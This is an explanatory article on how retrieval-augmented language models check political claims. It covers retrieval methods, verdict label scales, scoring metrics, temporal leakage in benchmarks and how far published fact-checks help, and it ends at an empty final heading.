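# Checking Political Claims with Retrieval-Augmented Language Models: Which Evidence Sources Make Verdicts Checkable

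## How does a language model check a political claim against sources?

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether statements are true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, an American website that rates politicians' statements, do this work by hand. *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, 2017) estimates that researching and writing up a typical claim takes about a day. Recent systems use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for much of this work, and usually let the model look things up before it answers.

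A claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. "Unemployment is above 5%" is a claim, while "the government has failed the unemployed" is an opinion. A verdict is the label a checker gives a claim, such as supported, refuted or not enough information. A primary source is the original record a claim is about, such as a dataset, roll-call vote, law or official report. A secondary source is someone else's account of those records, such as a news story or published fact-check. A model that reads only a newspaper's summary of a jobs report will repeat any errors in the summary.

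In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant passages from documents or data and adds them to a language model's prompt, next to the claim, so that the model can answer from them. Without this step, the model relies on its training data, which ends at a cutoff date, and the reader has no sources to check. Its verdicts can also be much less accurate. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on 500 real claims from *AVeriTeC* (2023), a test collection that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given no evidence, chose the right one of four verdicts for 53.2% of the claims. InFact, which uses GPT-4o with a store of web articles, reached 72.4%, though some of that gain may come from other parts of its design.

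Attempts to automate fact-checking predate retrieval-augmented language models. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, credit a 2014 proposal by Vlachos and Riedel with the basic plan of finding claims, finding evidence and producing a verdict. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, then released LIAR, a set of 12,836 short statements with PolitiFact's ratings. His classifiers used the wording and some facts about the speaker, but no evidence. The best one chose the correct label out of six about 27% of the time, against 21% for always guessing the most common label. In the same year, Hassan and colleagues described ClaimBuster, which had used closed captions to score each sentence of the 2016 US election debates, live, for how much it deserved checking. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims from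 Wikipedia sentences. A system earned credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returned the sentences that justified the label. Language models with retrieval arrived in 2020, and AVeriTeC later paired real claims with evidence from the web.

### From a speech to a search query

Guo and colleagues divide the task into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, which covers both the verdict and its justification. Working systems break it down further, as the following invented example shows. Suppose a candidate says in a debate in March 2026, "It's a disgrace. Unemployment has doubled since the last election, and wages are falling." The election was in June 2024, when the unemployment rate was 4.1%. The latest published rate, for February 2026, is 5.3%.

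The first job is to choose what to check, because most political talk offers nothing to verify. Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*, had trained coders label the candidates' sentences from every US general-election presidential debate between 1960 and 2016. About 66% contained no factual claim. Another 10% contained one that the public would hardly care about, such as "I was Governor of Georgia for four years", and 24% were worth checking. Hassan and colleagues trained ClaimBuster on an earlier round of these labels. For a sentence $x$ it computes

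$$\text{score}(x) = P(\text{check-worthy} \mid x)$$

and puts the highest scores at the top of a list for journalists. The judgement behind the labels is partly a matter of taste. Guo and colleagues point out that the importance of a claim differs between social groups and changes over time, and they describe a narrower criterion that some researchers prefer: whether readily available evidence could verify the statement at all. On either criterion "it's a disgrace" drops out as an opinion and the rest of the candidate's sentence stays.

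The remaining text makes two claims, "unemployment has doubled since the last election" and "wages are falling". A single label would fit badly if one were true and the other false, so the model splits the text into atomic claims, single statements that it can check one at a time. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) explains that PolitiFact's editors also examine the pieces of a compound statement, but then rate the statement as a whole.

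Each atomic claim also has to make sense outside the speech it came from, so the model fills in what the speaker left implicit. It might rewrite the first claim as "the national unemployment rate in the latest monthly figures is at least twice the rate in June 2024". This rewrite is already an interpretation, because the candidate could have meant the number of unemployed people or the rate in one region, and checking either of those would require different data.

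Next the model writes search queries. Copying the claim into the search box often works poorly because the evidence that refutes a claim may share few words with it. Thorne and colleagues give the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". A sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it without mentioning Fiji. For the unemployment claim, useful queries target the two missing facts, such as "unemployment rate June 2024" and "unemployment rate latest monthly release". The annotators of *AVeriTeC* worked similarly, recording their evidence as questions and answers. Each answer came with the address of a web page unless the annotator had found none.

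Social media posts need cleaning before the search for evidence. In *Face the Facts!*, Russo, Menini and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract the factual core of each post. It reduced a furious post about vaccines, with hashtags, to a one-sentence claim that 53 people in Gibraltar had died within ten days of a Pfizer injection.

### Ranking documents and choosing passages

A retriever is the component that orders documents by how well they match a query. Sparse retrievers compare words. The standard one, BM25, gives document $d$ the following score for query $q$:

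$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for rare words and small for common ones, so a match on "unemployment" counts for more than a match on "since". The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit how much repeated words or length can raise a document's score.

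BM25 has no notion of synonyms. If the statistics office headlines its release "Jobless rate at 5.3%", the word "unemployment" in the query adds nothing to that headline's score. Dense retrievers deal with this by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts of similar meaning. The retriever compares the query's list with each document's list, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

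$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The query is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the office's release is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an article on election turnout is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three lists have length 1, so the denominator is 1. The release scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the turnout article scores 0.36, so the release ranks first even if it shares no words with the query.

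Hybrid retrievers run both methods and use another model to reorder the combined results. Other retrievers use a large language model to compute the embeddings. These take more compute to run but usually work better on messy queries.

All of these scores measure resemblance to the claim, not evidence of whether it is true. A news story headlined "Candidate: unemployment has doubled since election" would closely match the claim in words and meaning but establish only that the candidate had said so.

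The figure needed to check a claim may occupy one line of a forty-page release, so systems cut documents into short passages, or chunks, and rank those. Checking the invented claim requires both the passage with 4.1% for June 2024 and the one with 5.3% for February 2026. About 17% of the claims in FEVER also required combining several sentences. When Thorne and colleagues replaced the parts of their own system one by one with perfect human annotations, they found that picking the right sentences was the hardest part of the task.

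### Verdict and justification

With both figures in its prompt, the model can compare them. The rate has risen from 4.1% to 5.3%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or 29% (5.3 / 4.1 ≈ 1.29). Doubling would have taken it to 8.2%, so the verdict is "refuted". The model checks the claim about wages separately, using the same steps. If the search finds no wage figures, the model should abstain by answering "not enough information".

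The final step is the justification, the text that a reader actually sees. For the unemployment claim a good one might run:

> The claim is refuted. The national statistics office put the unemployment rate at 4.1% in June 2024, the month of the election, and at 5.3% in February 2026, the latest month available. The rate rose by 29%, and a doubling would require a rate of 8.2%. Both figures are seasonally adjusted rates for people aged 16 and over.

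In a real system, links to the two releases would accompany the figures. Guo and colleagues consider a bare list of retrieved documents weak justification because it omits how the checker used the evidence and what the checker assumed. They also distinguish an explanation's plausibility (how convincing it is) from its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the verdict). Language models easily write plausible explanations, but it is much harder to establish that those explanations are faithful. This is a reason to prefer justifications whose every step the reader can redo without trusting the model's account of its reasoning.

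### How well retrieval works on mixed sources

In a benchmark presented at the 2025 International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG), Russo and colleagues tested the process from search to written verdict under conditions closer to those of a newsroom. The claims came from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. Each was written in a neutral journalistic style, in the style of a social media post, and as posts expressing an emotion such as anger or fear. In the easier condition, the retriever searched a collection of Full Fact articles, one of which dealt with the claim. The table shows the share of claims for which the retriever ranked that article first.

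| Retriever | Neutral claim | Social media style | Emotional post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (BM25) | 0.903 | 0.770 | 0.778 |
| Dense (embeddings) | 0.905 | 0.799 | 0.839 |
| Hybrid | 0.966 | 0.937 | 0.905 |
| LLM-based | 0.960 | 0.937 | 0.938 |

The sparse retriever, which matches words, becomes much less accurate when a post adds hashtags and angry language to the claim, while the LLM-based retriever loses very little accuracy. Extracting the factual claim before searching raised the sparse retriever's score on emotional posts to 0.835.

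The harder condition matters more for new claims, which nobody has checked yet. The researchers removed Full Fact's articles and kept only the reliable sources those articles linked to, cut into 9,983 chunks. They chose this design after working with about 20 professional fact-checkers, who said they go to trusted sites rather than rely on open web search. Retrieval from a collection chosen in advance is called curated retrieval. With Full Fact's articles in the collection, the LLM-based retriever placed at least one relevant chunk in its top ten for every neutral claim. Without them, it did so for 68.3% of neutral claims and 63.7% of emotional posts. The hybrid retriever did about equally well. Cleaning the query with fact extraction did not always help. It raised the LLM-based retriever's score on emotional posts to 67.1%, but lowered the hybrid retriever's score on social media claims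 from 65.2% to 60.2%.

For nearly a third of the neutral claims, the model would have had to write its verdict from ten passages, none of which came from the sources behind the original fact-check. Some of those passages may still have been usable, since the benchmark counts only documents that Full Fact had linked. In other respects the measure is lenient. It counts one relevant passage in ten as success, although each claim had about four related documents on average and any one of them probably held only part of the answer. The test was also easier than searching the web because the collection contained no junk.

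The models' verdicts from mixed sources scored slightly worse on most automatic measures than their verdicts from fact-checks, but on a manual reading most were still consistent with the claim and faithful to the passages. The five writing models were small Llama and Mistral models, far weaker than those available in late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would write. However, a better writing model does not help when retrieval leaves the right document out of its prompt.

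Three evaluators also compared pairs of verdicts for 72 claims, all written from Full Fact's articles. They mostly found verdicts from models with no special training more informative, even when compared with the reference verdicts. Full Fact's journalists wrote the reference verdicts for the neutral claims. ChatGPT generated those for the social media and emotional versions, and people then edited them. Models fine-tuned on these references were better at matching the emotional tone of a post. Russo and colleagues suggest that the reference verdicts may have seemed less informative because Full Fact writes its verdicts to accompany a full article. The evaluators judged informativeness, effectiveness and emotional fit, but not accuracy, so their preferences are not evidence that a verdict is right.

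### Label scales

PolitiFact rates statements on a six-step scale. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) merges these steps into coarser scales to see how much the choice of labels affects a model's score. The table paraphrases PolitiFact's definitions.

| PolitiFact label | Meaning | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing important missing | Mostly true | Mostly true |
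| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification | Mostly true | Mostly true |
| Half True | Partly accurate; omits important details or context | Half true | Mostly true |
| Mostly False | Some truth, but ignores critical facts | Mostly false | Mostly false |
| False | Not accurate | Mostly false | Mostly false |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | Mostly false | Mostly false |

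PolitiFact's scale measures more than accuracy. Mostly True and Half True also depend on what a statement leaves out, and Pants on Fire depends on how absurd it is. The invented unemployment claim is hard to rate on this scale. Unemployment did rise, so an editor could defend Mostly False because the claim has an element of truth, or False because the actual rise of 29% is nowhere near 100%. At PolitiFact, a panel of at least three editors settles such questions, but a model has only the definitions and whatever examples it has seen.

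Most research systems use labels that describe how a claim relates to the evidence. FEVER has three: supported, refuted and not enough information. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because systems often assume the evidence is correct, and a claim supported by a wrong source can still be false. AVeriTeC has a fourth label, conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, for claims on which sources disagree and claims that rest on selectively chosen facts. Much political speech fits this label. For example, a candidate may correctly quote the one month in which unemployment jumped but leave out the other months.

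Verdicts on the two kinds of scale cannot be translated into each other. Half True rates a statement, whereas "not enough information" describes the evidence and has no equivalent on PolitiFact's scale. A model that must answer with one of PolitiFact's labels therefore cannot abstain.

Deciding when to abstain requires a strict reading of the evidence. In their instructions for FEVER's annotators, Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. They asked for the label "not enough information", although most people would call the claim refuted, because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule that out. Even with guidance of this kind, annotators sometimes disagreed, and their agreement score (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.68.

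### How researchers score verdicts

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims that receive the right label. It misleads when one label is much commoner than the others. Take an invented test of 100 claims, 70 of which deserve "refuted", and a system that gives these answers:

| Correct label | Answered refuted | Answered supported | Answered not enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
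| Refuted | 63 | 5 | 2 | 70 |
| Supported | 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Not enough information | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The system is right 63 + 12 + 2 = 77 times, an accuracy of 77%. Precision and recall look at one label at a time. Precision is the share of the system's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that actually get it. For "supported", precision is 12/18 ≈ 0.67 and recall is 12/20 = 0.60. F1 combines the two into one number that is high only if both are high:

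$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

This gives 0.63 for "supported". The same calculation gives 0.85 for "refuted" and only 0.29 for "not enough information", where the system found two of the ten cases. Macro F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, (0.85 + 0.63 + 0.29) / 3 = 0.59, so each label has equal weight however rare it is. A program that answered "refuted" to everything would be 70% accurate, but its macro F1 would be 0.27.

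Scores from different label scales are not comparable. Sahitaj and colleagues tested Llama 3 models on 17,856 PolitiFact claims. The best model, when given search results, reached a macro F1 of 0.35 on five labels (with Pants on Fire counted as False), 0.55 on three and 0.75 on two. Some of that rise is automatic, since random guessing would score 0.20, 0.33 and 0.50. But the margin over guessing also grows, from 0.15 to 0.25, so the finer distinctions are themselves harder to make. Newer models would presumably do better on all three scales. To interpret such results, readers need to know how many labels there were and which ones the researchers merged. For example, the two-label version counts statements that PolitiFact faulted for leaving out important details as mostly true.

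### What makes a verdict checkable

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Hallucination to Truth*, that label scores reduce each answer to correct or incorrect and ignore the quality of the reasoning. For example, the system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but it chose the right label and found the right evidence for only 31.87%, so more than a third of its correct labels lacked the right evidence.

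Professional fact-checkers hold themselves to a stricter standard. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) requires organisations that apply for its badge to identify their sources in enough detail for readers to replicate the work, unless naming a source would endanger someone (*The commitments of the Code of Principles*). They must also use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and explain why when they use secondary ones instead. Adair says PolitiFact attaches a source list to every rating so that readers can judge for themselves whether they agree. For a machine-written verdict, this standard amounts to four tests.

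1. The reader can open the source. The name of an agency is too little; the verdict needs a link to the document or table. Web pages disappear, so an archived copy helps, and the makers of AVeriTeC saved one of every page they used as evidence. A source behind a paywall passes only for those who pay.
2. The reader can find the passage or figure. A link to a forty-page report fails unless the verdict also gives the page, the quoted sentence, or the row and column.
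3. The reader can repeat the inference. In the unemployment case this means dividing 5.3 by 4.1 and comparing the result with 2. If the conclusion depends on a step that only the model took, the test fails.
4. The reader can see which definitions the checker chose: which measure of unemployment, which months, which meaning of "since the election".

A verdict is checkable if it passes these tests, though passing does not guarantee that it is true. A true verdict may also fail every test. "Refuted: official statistics show that unemployment has not doubled" is correct in the invented case but gives the reader no way to check it. Sahitaj and colleagues print a similar answer from a real system, about a New York Times editorial that had blamed a map from Sarah Palin's political action committee for inciting a shooting. The model answered False, in agreement with PolitiFact, and explained that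 the newspaper had issued a correction. The explanation contains no link to the correction, no date and no quotation, although the system's prompt included search results with that information. Human annotators make the same mistake. When Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 of FEVER's examples, only four had the wrong label, and most of the faulty ones had the right label but not enough evidence to prove it.

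Conversely, a verdict can be checkable but wrong. Suppose the model retrieves the overall unemployment rate of 4.1% for June 2024 and, from a neighbouring table, a youth rate of 8.4% for February 2026, which is also invented. It divides the second by the first, gets 2.05 and declares the claim supported. It links both tables, quotes both figures and labels each with its age group. A reader who follows the links will notice that the first figure covers all adults and the second only the young. Without the age groups and links, the calculation would have looked sound.

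## How much do published fact-checks help?

A published fact-check is the most convenient evidence a model can find, because a journalist has already located the records and used them to reach a verdict. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much fact-checks help in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They collected PolitiFact's fact-checks from 2007 to October 2024 and asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict the rating PolitiFact had given each claim. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six labels or answer "not enough information". The main results cover 6,137 claims.

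### Memory, reasoning, search and summaries

The experiment had four conditions. In the first, a model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, and answered from memory. The second used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The third used models with built-in web search. The fourth gave models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had condensed 24,451 articles to a paragraph each, and a dense retriever picked the three, six or nine paragraphs closest to the claim. Reasoning and search models were also tested with six summaries. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models.

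| Model | Memory | Web search | Six summaries | Search and six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |

Answering from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning added 0.06 on average, though Google's reasoning model did slightly worse than its standard one. Search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's. With summaries, almost every model did well, and only the smallest Llama still did poorly. GPT-4o, the best standard model, reached 0.90. Adding search to the summaries did not always help, as GPT-4o mini did better with the summaries alone.

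DeVerna and colleagues report a mean gain of 233% from the summaries. Each gain is the increase divided by the starting score, so it depends heavily on how low that score was. Llama 3.2 11B gained 351%, going from 0.15 to 0.66, but still finished below the 0.76 that GPT-4o scored with web search and no summaries. Because GPT-4o with search started so much higher, it gained only 21% from the summaries.

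The retriever placed the right summary among the top three for 96% of claims and among the top six for 98%. The task was easy because the query was the claim in PolitiFact's own wording and almost every claim had an article in the collection. A voter who half-remembers a line from a speech would give the retriever less information to search with. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System* (2025) reports that, on social media posts, retrieved fact-checks and their ratings raised Mistral Large's macro F1 from 0.27 to 0.63 on three labels. That is a large gain, but the score is still well below 0.90, even though there were half as many labels.

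The models also handled failed searches badly. They were told to answer "not enough information" when none of the summaries dealt with the claim, but they often gave a rating anyway. Many of their abstentions came when they had been given the right summary. This hardly affected the scores, because retrieval failed for only about 3% of claims. It would matter much more in ordinary use, where most of what people ask about has no fact-check.

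### What the search models cited

PolitiFact's articles are on the open web, so the search models could find them too. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini with search did so in 44%. Part of the benefit of web search in this experiment therefore came from finding PolitiFact's fact-checks. Google's models almost never gave a link, and DeVerna and colleagues suspect that these models scored low because they had trouble finding useful pages.

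OpenAI's models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and then government sites. PolitiFact was the most cited site, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also prominent. Most of these are secondary sources. About 36% of answers from GPT-4o with search had no link, so readers could not open their sources.

The researchers measured political leaning with a score based on who shared each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. It runs from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared, to +1, for one that only Republicans shared. The citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score, and they still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, scored nearly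 99% of the cited sites as generally credible. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the models, from their search tools, or from a tendency of accurate outlets to have left-leaning audiences. The score describes a site's audience, so it doesn't show whether a particular article is fair or whether the verdicts were harsher on one party. Conservative readers could still lose trust in a system if it mostly cites sources that their own side rarely shares.

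### Finding an answer or working one out

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. A model could score well by picking the summary that matched the claim and repeating its verdict.

With nine summaries, a program that always recognised the matching one and copied its label would have agreed with PolitiFact on 98% of claims, but GPT-4o agreed on only 86%. The best system, GPT-4o with search and six summaries, agreed on 92%. Many of its errors involved the label Pants on Fire, which it gave to only 64% of the statements that PolitiFact had rated that way. It apparently rated most of the others False.

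A proper control would be to give the same models the same summaries with the verdict, and any sentence that reveals it, removed. The drop in score would measure how much the models had copied, and any remaining advantage over answering from memory would measure how well they used the evidence. Attaching a wrong verdict to a sound summary would also be useful, because a model that reasons from the evidence would still choose the right label instead of copying the wrong one.

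*Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) comes close to the first of these controls. Annotators went through 2,982 PolitiFact articles and deleted every sentence that gave the verdict or interpreted the facts, about 18% of the text. The researchers then gave small models the full and the edited versions. With the edited versions, macro F1 on five labels (Pants on Fire counted as False) fell from 0.59 to 0.20 for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.48 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.37 to 0.26 for Mistral 7B. Some of the drop may come from losing useful explanation rather than the verdict, since the deleted commentary included reasoning that connected one fact to another. But on a sample of 200 edited articles, PolitiFact's labels and those of three human annotators agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa 0.71), so the remaining facts usually pointed to the right label. However, the annotators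 had an advantage because they had read some of the full articles while editing them.

Larger models do better, but still much worse than when the evidence includes the verdict. In *From Articles to Premises*, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026) removed the verdict sentences from 13,106 PolitiFact articles and had language models extract the main facts as separate statements. Given those facts, Llama 3.3 70B reached a macro F1 of 0.42 on five labels and 0.81 on two labels with the Half True claims left out. In DeVerna's experiment, Llama 3.2 90B, a model of similar size from the same family, scored 0.84 on six labels with the verdicts included. The comparison is not exactly controlled either, because the extracted facts number fewer than four per article on average and a summary may contain more. But the size of the gap suggests that most of the gain in DeVerna's experiment came from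 the verdict.

If a fact-check of the claim exists, a language model can usually find it and report its conclusion. The evidence supports this, but not the broader conclusion that DeVerna and colleagues draw. Finding existing fact-checks is useful because politicians repeat themselves. The verdict can also be checkable if the system links to the fact-check, where PolitiFact lists its sources, though readers have to go through that article to reach the primary source. The summaries in the experiment would not have helped them find it, because GPT-3.5 was asked for the main conclusion and supporting facts but not for the sources.

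### Evidence from before the fact-check

Looking up a published fact-check is fine when someone asks about an old claim, but a new claim doesn't have one yet. A test that lets a system use evidence published after the claim, often the fact-check itself, therefore can't show how well the system will check new claims, such as those made in a debate that evening. This test error is called temporal leakage.

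In *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, Chen, Kim and colleagues measured how much published fact-checks help, using 1,200 political claims from PolitiFact, 200 of which they kept for testing. Their system turned each claim into ten yes/no questions, searched Bing for each question, selected the most relevant passages and had a GPT-3.5 model summarise them. A smaller model, trained on 800 claims, then chose one of PolitiFact's six labels. The researchers always excluded PolitiFact's own pages and varied which other pages the search could return.

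| Evidence | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (claim, speaker and venue only) | 25.5% | 0.275 |
| Pages older than the claim, no fact-checking sites | 33.0% | 0.345 |
| Pages of any date, no fact-checking sites | 33.5% | 0.339 |
| Pages older than the claim, fact-checking sites allowed | 33.5% | 0.380 |
| Any page | 49.0% | 0.485 |
| PolitiFact's written justification, without the label | 57.5% | 0.578 |

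Excluding either fact-checking sites or pages published after the claim removes most of the benefit of searching. The unrestricted search evidently did well because it found what other fact-checkers had written about the same statement. The last row gives another estimate of what a model can do with a fact-checker's reasoning but no label. The model was small and the test set had only 200 claims, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

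One of their examples shows how older evidence can mislead. In October 2016 a speaker said that emergency-room visits for salmonella and similar illnesses had spiked when San Francisco banned plastic grocery bags. A search limited to earlier pages finds a 2013 HuffPost story about a study that reported a 46% rise in deaths from foodborne illness after the ban. A search without a date limit also finds a newspaper page, published the month after the claim, that says the study's methods were open to question and rates the claim Mostly False. A system that stopped at the older story would have reached the wrong verdict, with a source and a figure to support it.

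More often, the older pages did not contain enough information. Chen and colleagues had people use the system's summaries to try to answer 161 questions about 50 claims. With the more faithful of two sets of summaries, 36% of the questions were unanswerable, and 36 of the 50 claims had at least one such question.

Leakage inflates accuracy less when a test already excludes fact-checking sites. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) dated the evidence in AVeriTeC, the collection of real claims paired with web pages, after removing pages from fact-checking sites. They then asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model, to label 2,513 claims as supported or refuted. It was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence known to predate the claim and 84.4% with all the evidence. However, for over half of the claims they could not establish that any of the evidence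 was older, so the model had no evidence to read in the restricted test. Among the rest, later evidence added 3.1 percentage points, which they treat as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They found no effect on QuanTemp++, a second collection in which little of the evidence postdates the claims.

Hindsight can also come from a model's training. When Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B no evidence and replaced the names in the claims with placeholders, the share of true claims it identified as true fell from 42% to 13%. The share did not fall for GPT-2 XL, an old model trained on text from before most of the events. Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because most of the claims were false and it labelled more of those false without the names.

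Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, explain that evidence against a new falsehood is often missing because nobody publishes a refutation before someone makes the claim. For example, fact-checkers refuted the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil from shark livers. Their article then became the counter-evidence that later searches find.

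Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or misleading claims. In 20 cases the fact-checkers found evidence that contradicted the claim directly, such as official statistics. In 49 they had to know what the claim was based on, for example a misread law or a satirical article. In five they reported that no trustworthy evidence supported the claim, and in one they relied on experts. A system that searches only for text resembling the claim, as systems did in 2022 when the paper was written, can manage the first kind of refutation but will usually miss the second. A current model that can browse may be able to trace a rumour to its source, so the figure of 20 out of 75 applies to the older method and is not a permanent limit. Their argument does show that fact-checks can add to the public record, because fact-checkers sometimes interview people or request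 documents, and no search engine can retrieve what they learned until they publish it.

### Newer models

The models in DeVerna's experiment date from early 2025 or before, and their successors are much better at checking new claims. The best evidence comes from *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adds claims from professional fact-checkers every quarter. The researchers tested models on 1,000 claims from the first three months of 2026, after every model's training data ended, and barred sources published after each claim. The table shows how often the models correctly judged a claim acceptable, unacceptable or undecidable.

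| Model | Memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |

GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in DeVerna's study, comes last with search, about 30 points behind the leaders. The best of the newer models can evidently check most new claims without the fact-check, a much more hopeful result than Chen's. But the two tests are not equivalent. *VeriTaS* covers all topics and uses far coarser labels than PolitiFact. Many of its claims include images or videos, and about half are corrected versions of false claims, written by a language model to balance the set. Gemini scored 81% without search on events it could not have read about, which suggests that a model can guess many of the verdicts from plausibility alone. The searches may also have returned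 pages published after the date limit, since Lu and Setiawan cite research showing that search engines' date filters let such pages through.

Two other tests provide limited evidence. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. The model scored how misleading each claim was, and the researchers split the scores into true and false at a cutoff chosen on the same data. Macro F1 was 0.725. The model correctly labelled 91% of the false or mostly false claims but only 66% of the true or mostly true ones. *Althea* (2026) reports that ChatGPT with GPT-5 got ten claims out of ten right, Google's AI Mode nine and Perplexity eight. Ten claims are too few to rank the tools, since one that is right three-quarters of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 tries. None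 of these tests repeats DeVerna's four conditions, so we don't know how much a verdict-free summary would help a model of late 2026.

### How far fact-checkers agree

All of these scores treat the fact-checkers' labels as correct. One way to test that assumption is to see whether different organisations rate the same statement alike. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two seldom examined the same statement. When they did, they agreed well on clear truths and falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as Half True or Mostly False. *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had rated. After the researchers allowed for minor differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

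These findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues asked whether the verdicts contradicted each other, while Lim asked whether they matched on a finer scale. The claims also differed, since Snopes checks many viral rumours, which tend to be simply false, and the Post concentrates on what politicians say. Fact-checkers are therefore a dependable guide to whether a claim is broadly right or wrong, but a weaker guide to exactly how true it is. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by also counting a label as correct if it was one step away from PolitiFact's. With older pages only, their system scored 33.0% on exact matches and 74.5% on the looser measure, although it scored 68.0% on the looser measure when given only the claim.

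This is another reason to be careful with the figure of 0.90. If two experienced newsrooms often disagree over Half True and Mostly False, a system that almost always reproduces PolitiFact's label is matching the judgement of one group of editors. It might have chosen a different label if it had used another organisation's archive.

Some scholars object to the whole practice. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that fact-checkers have no systematic way of choosing statements, that they bundle several facts into one rating or split one statement into several, and that they rate predictions and claims about causes as if they were simple matters of fact. Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that the critics had generalised from difficult cases, and that fact-checkers who examined the same political advertisements reached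 consistent verdicts. Her reply answers the criticism of the ratings better than the criticism of how statements are chosen. Consistent verdicts are good evidence that the ratings are not arbitrary, though organisations that shared a blind spot would also agree. Consistency does not show that the checked statements are typical of what politicians say, and they plainly are not. Glockner and colleagues found that by 2021 fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact chose to check were true or mostly true.

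For an automated system, the selection problem is mainly one of coverage. The system can use a collection of fact-checks to look up a notorious falsehood, but it is unlikely to find confirmation of an unremarkable truth there. The collection doesn't show how often a politician lies, and a statement's absence from it is not a sign that the statement is true.

### How many fact-checks there are

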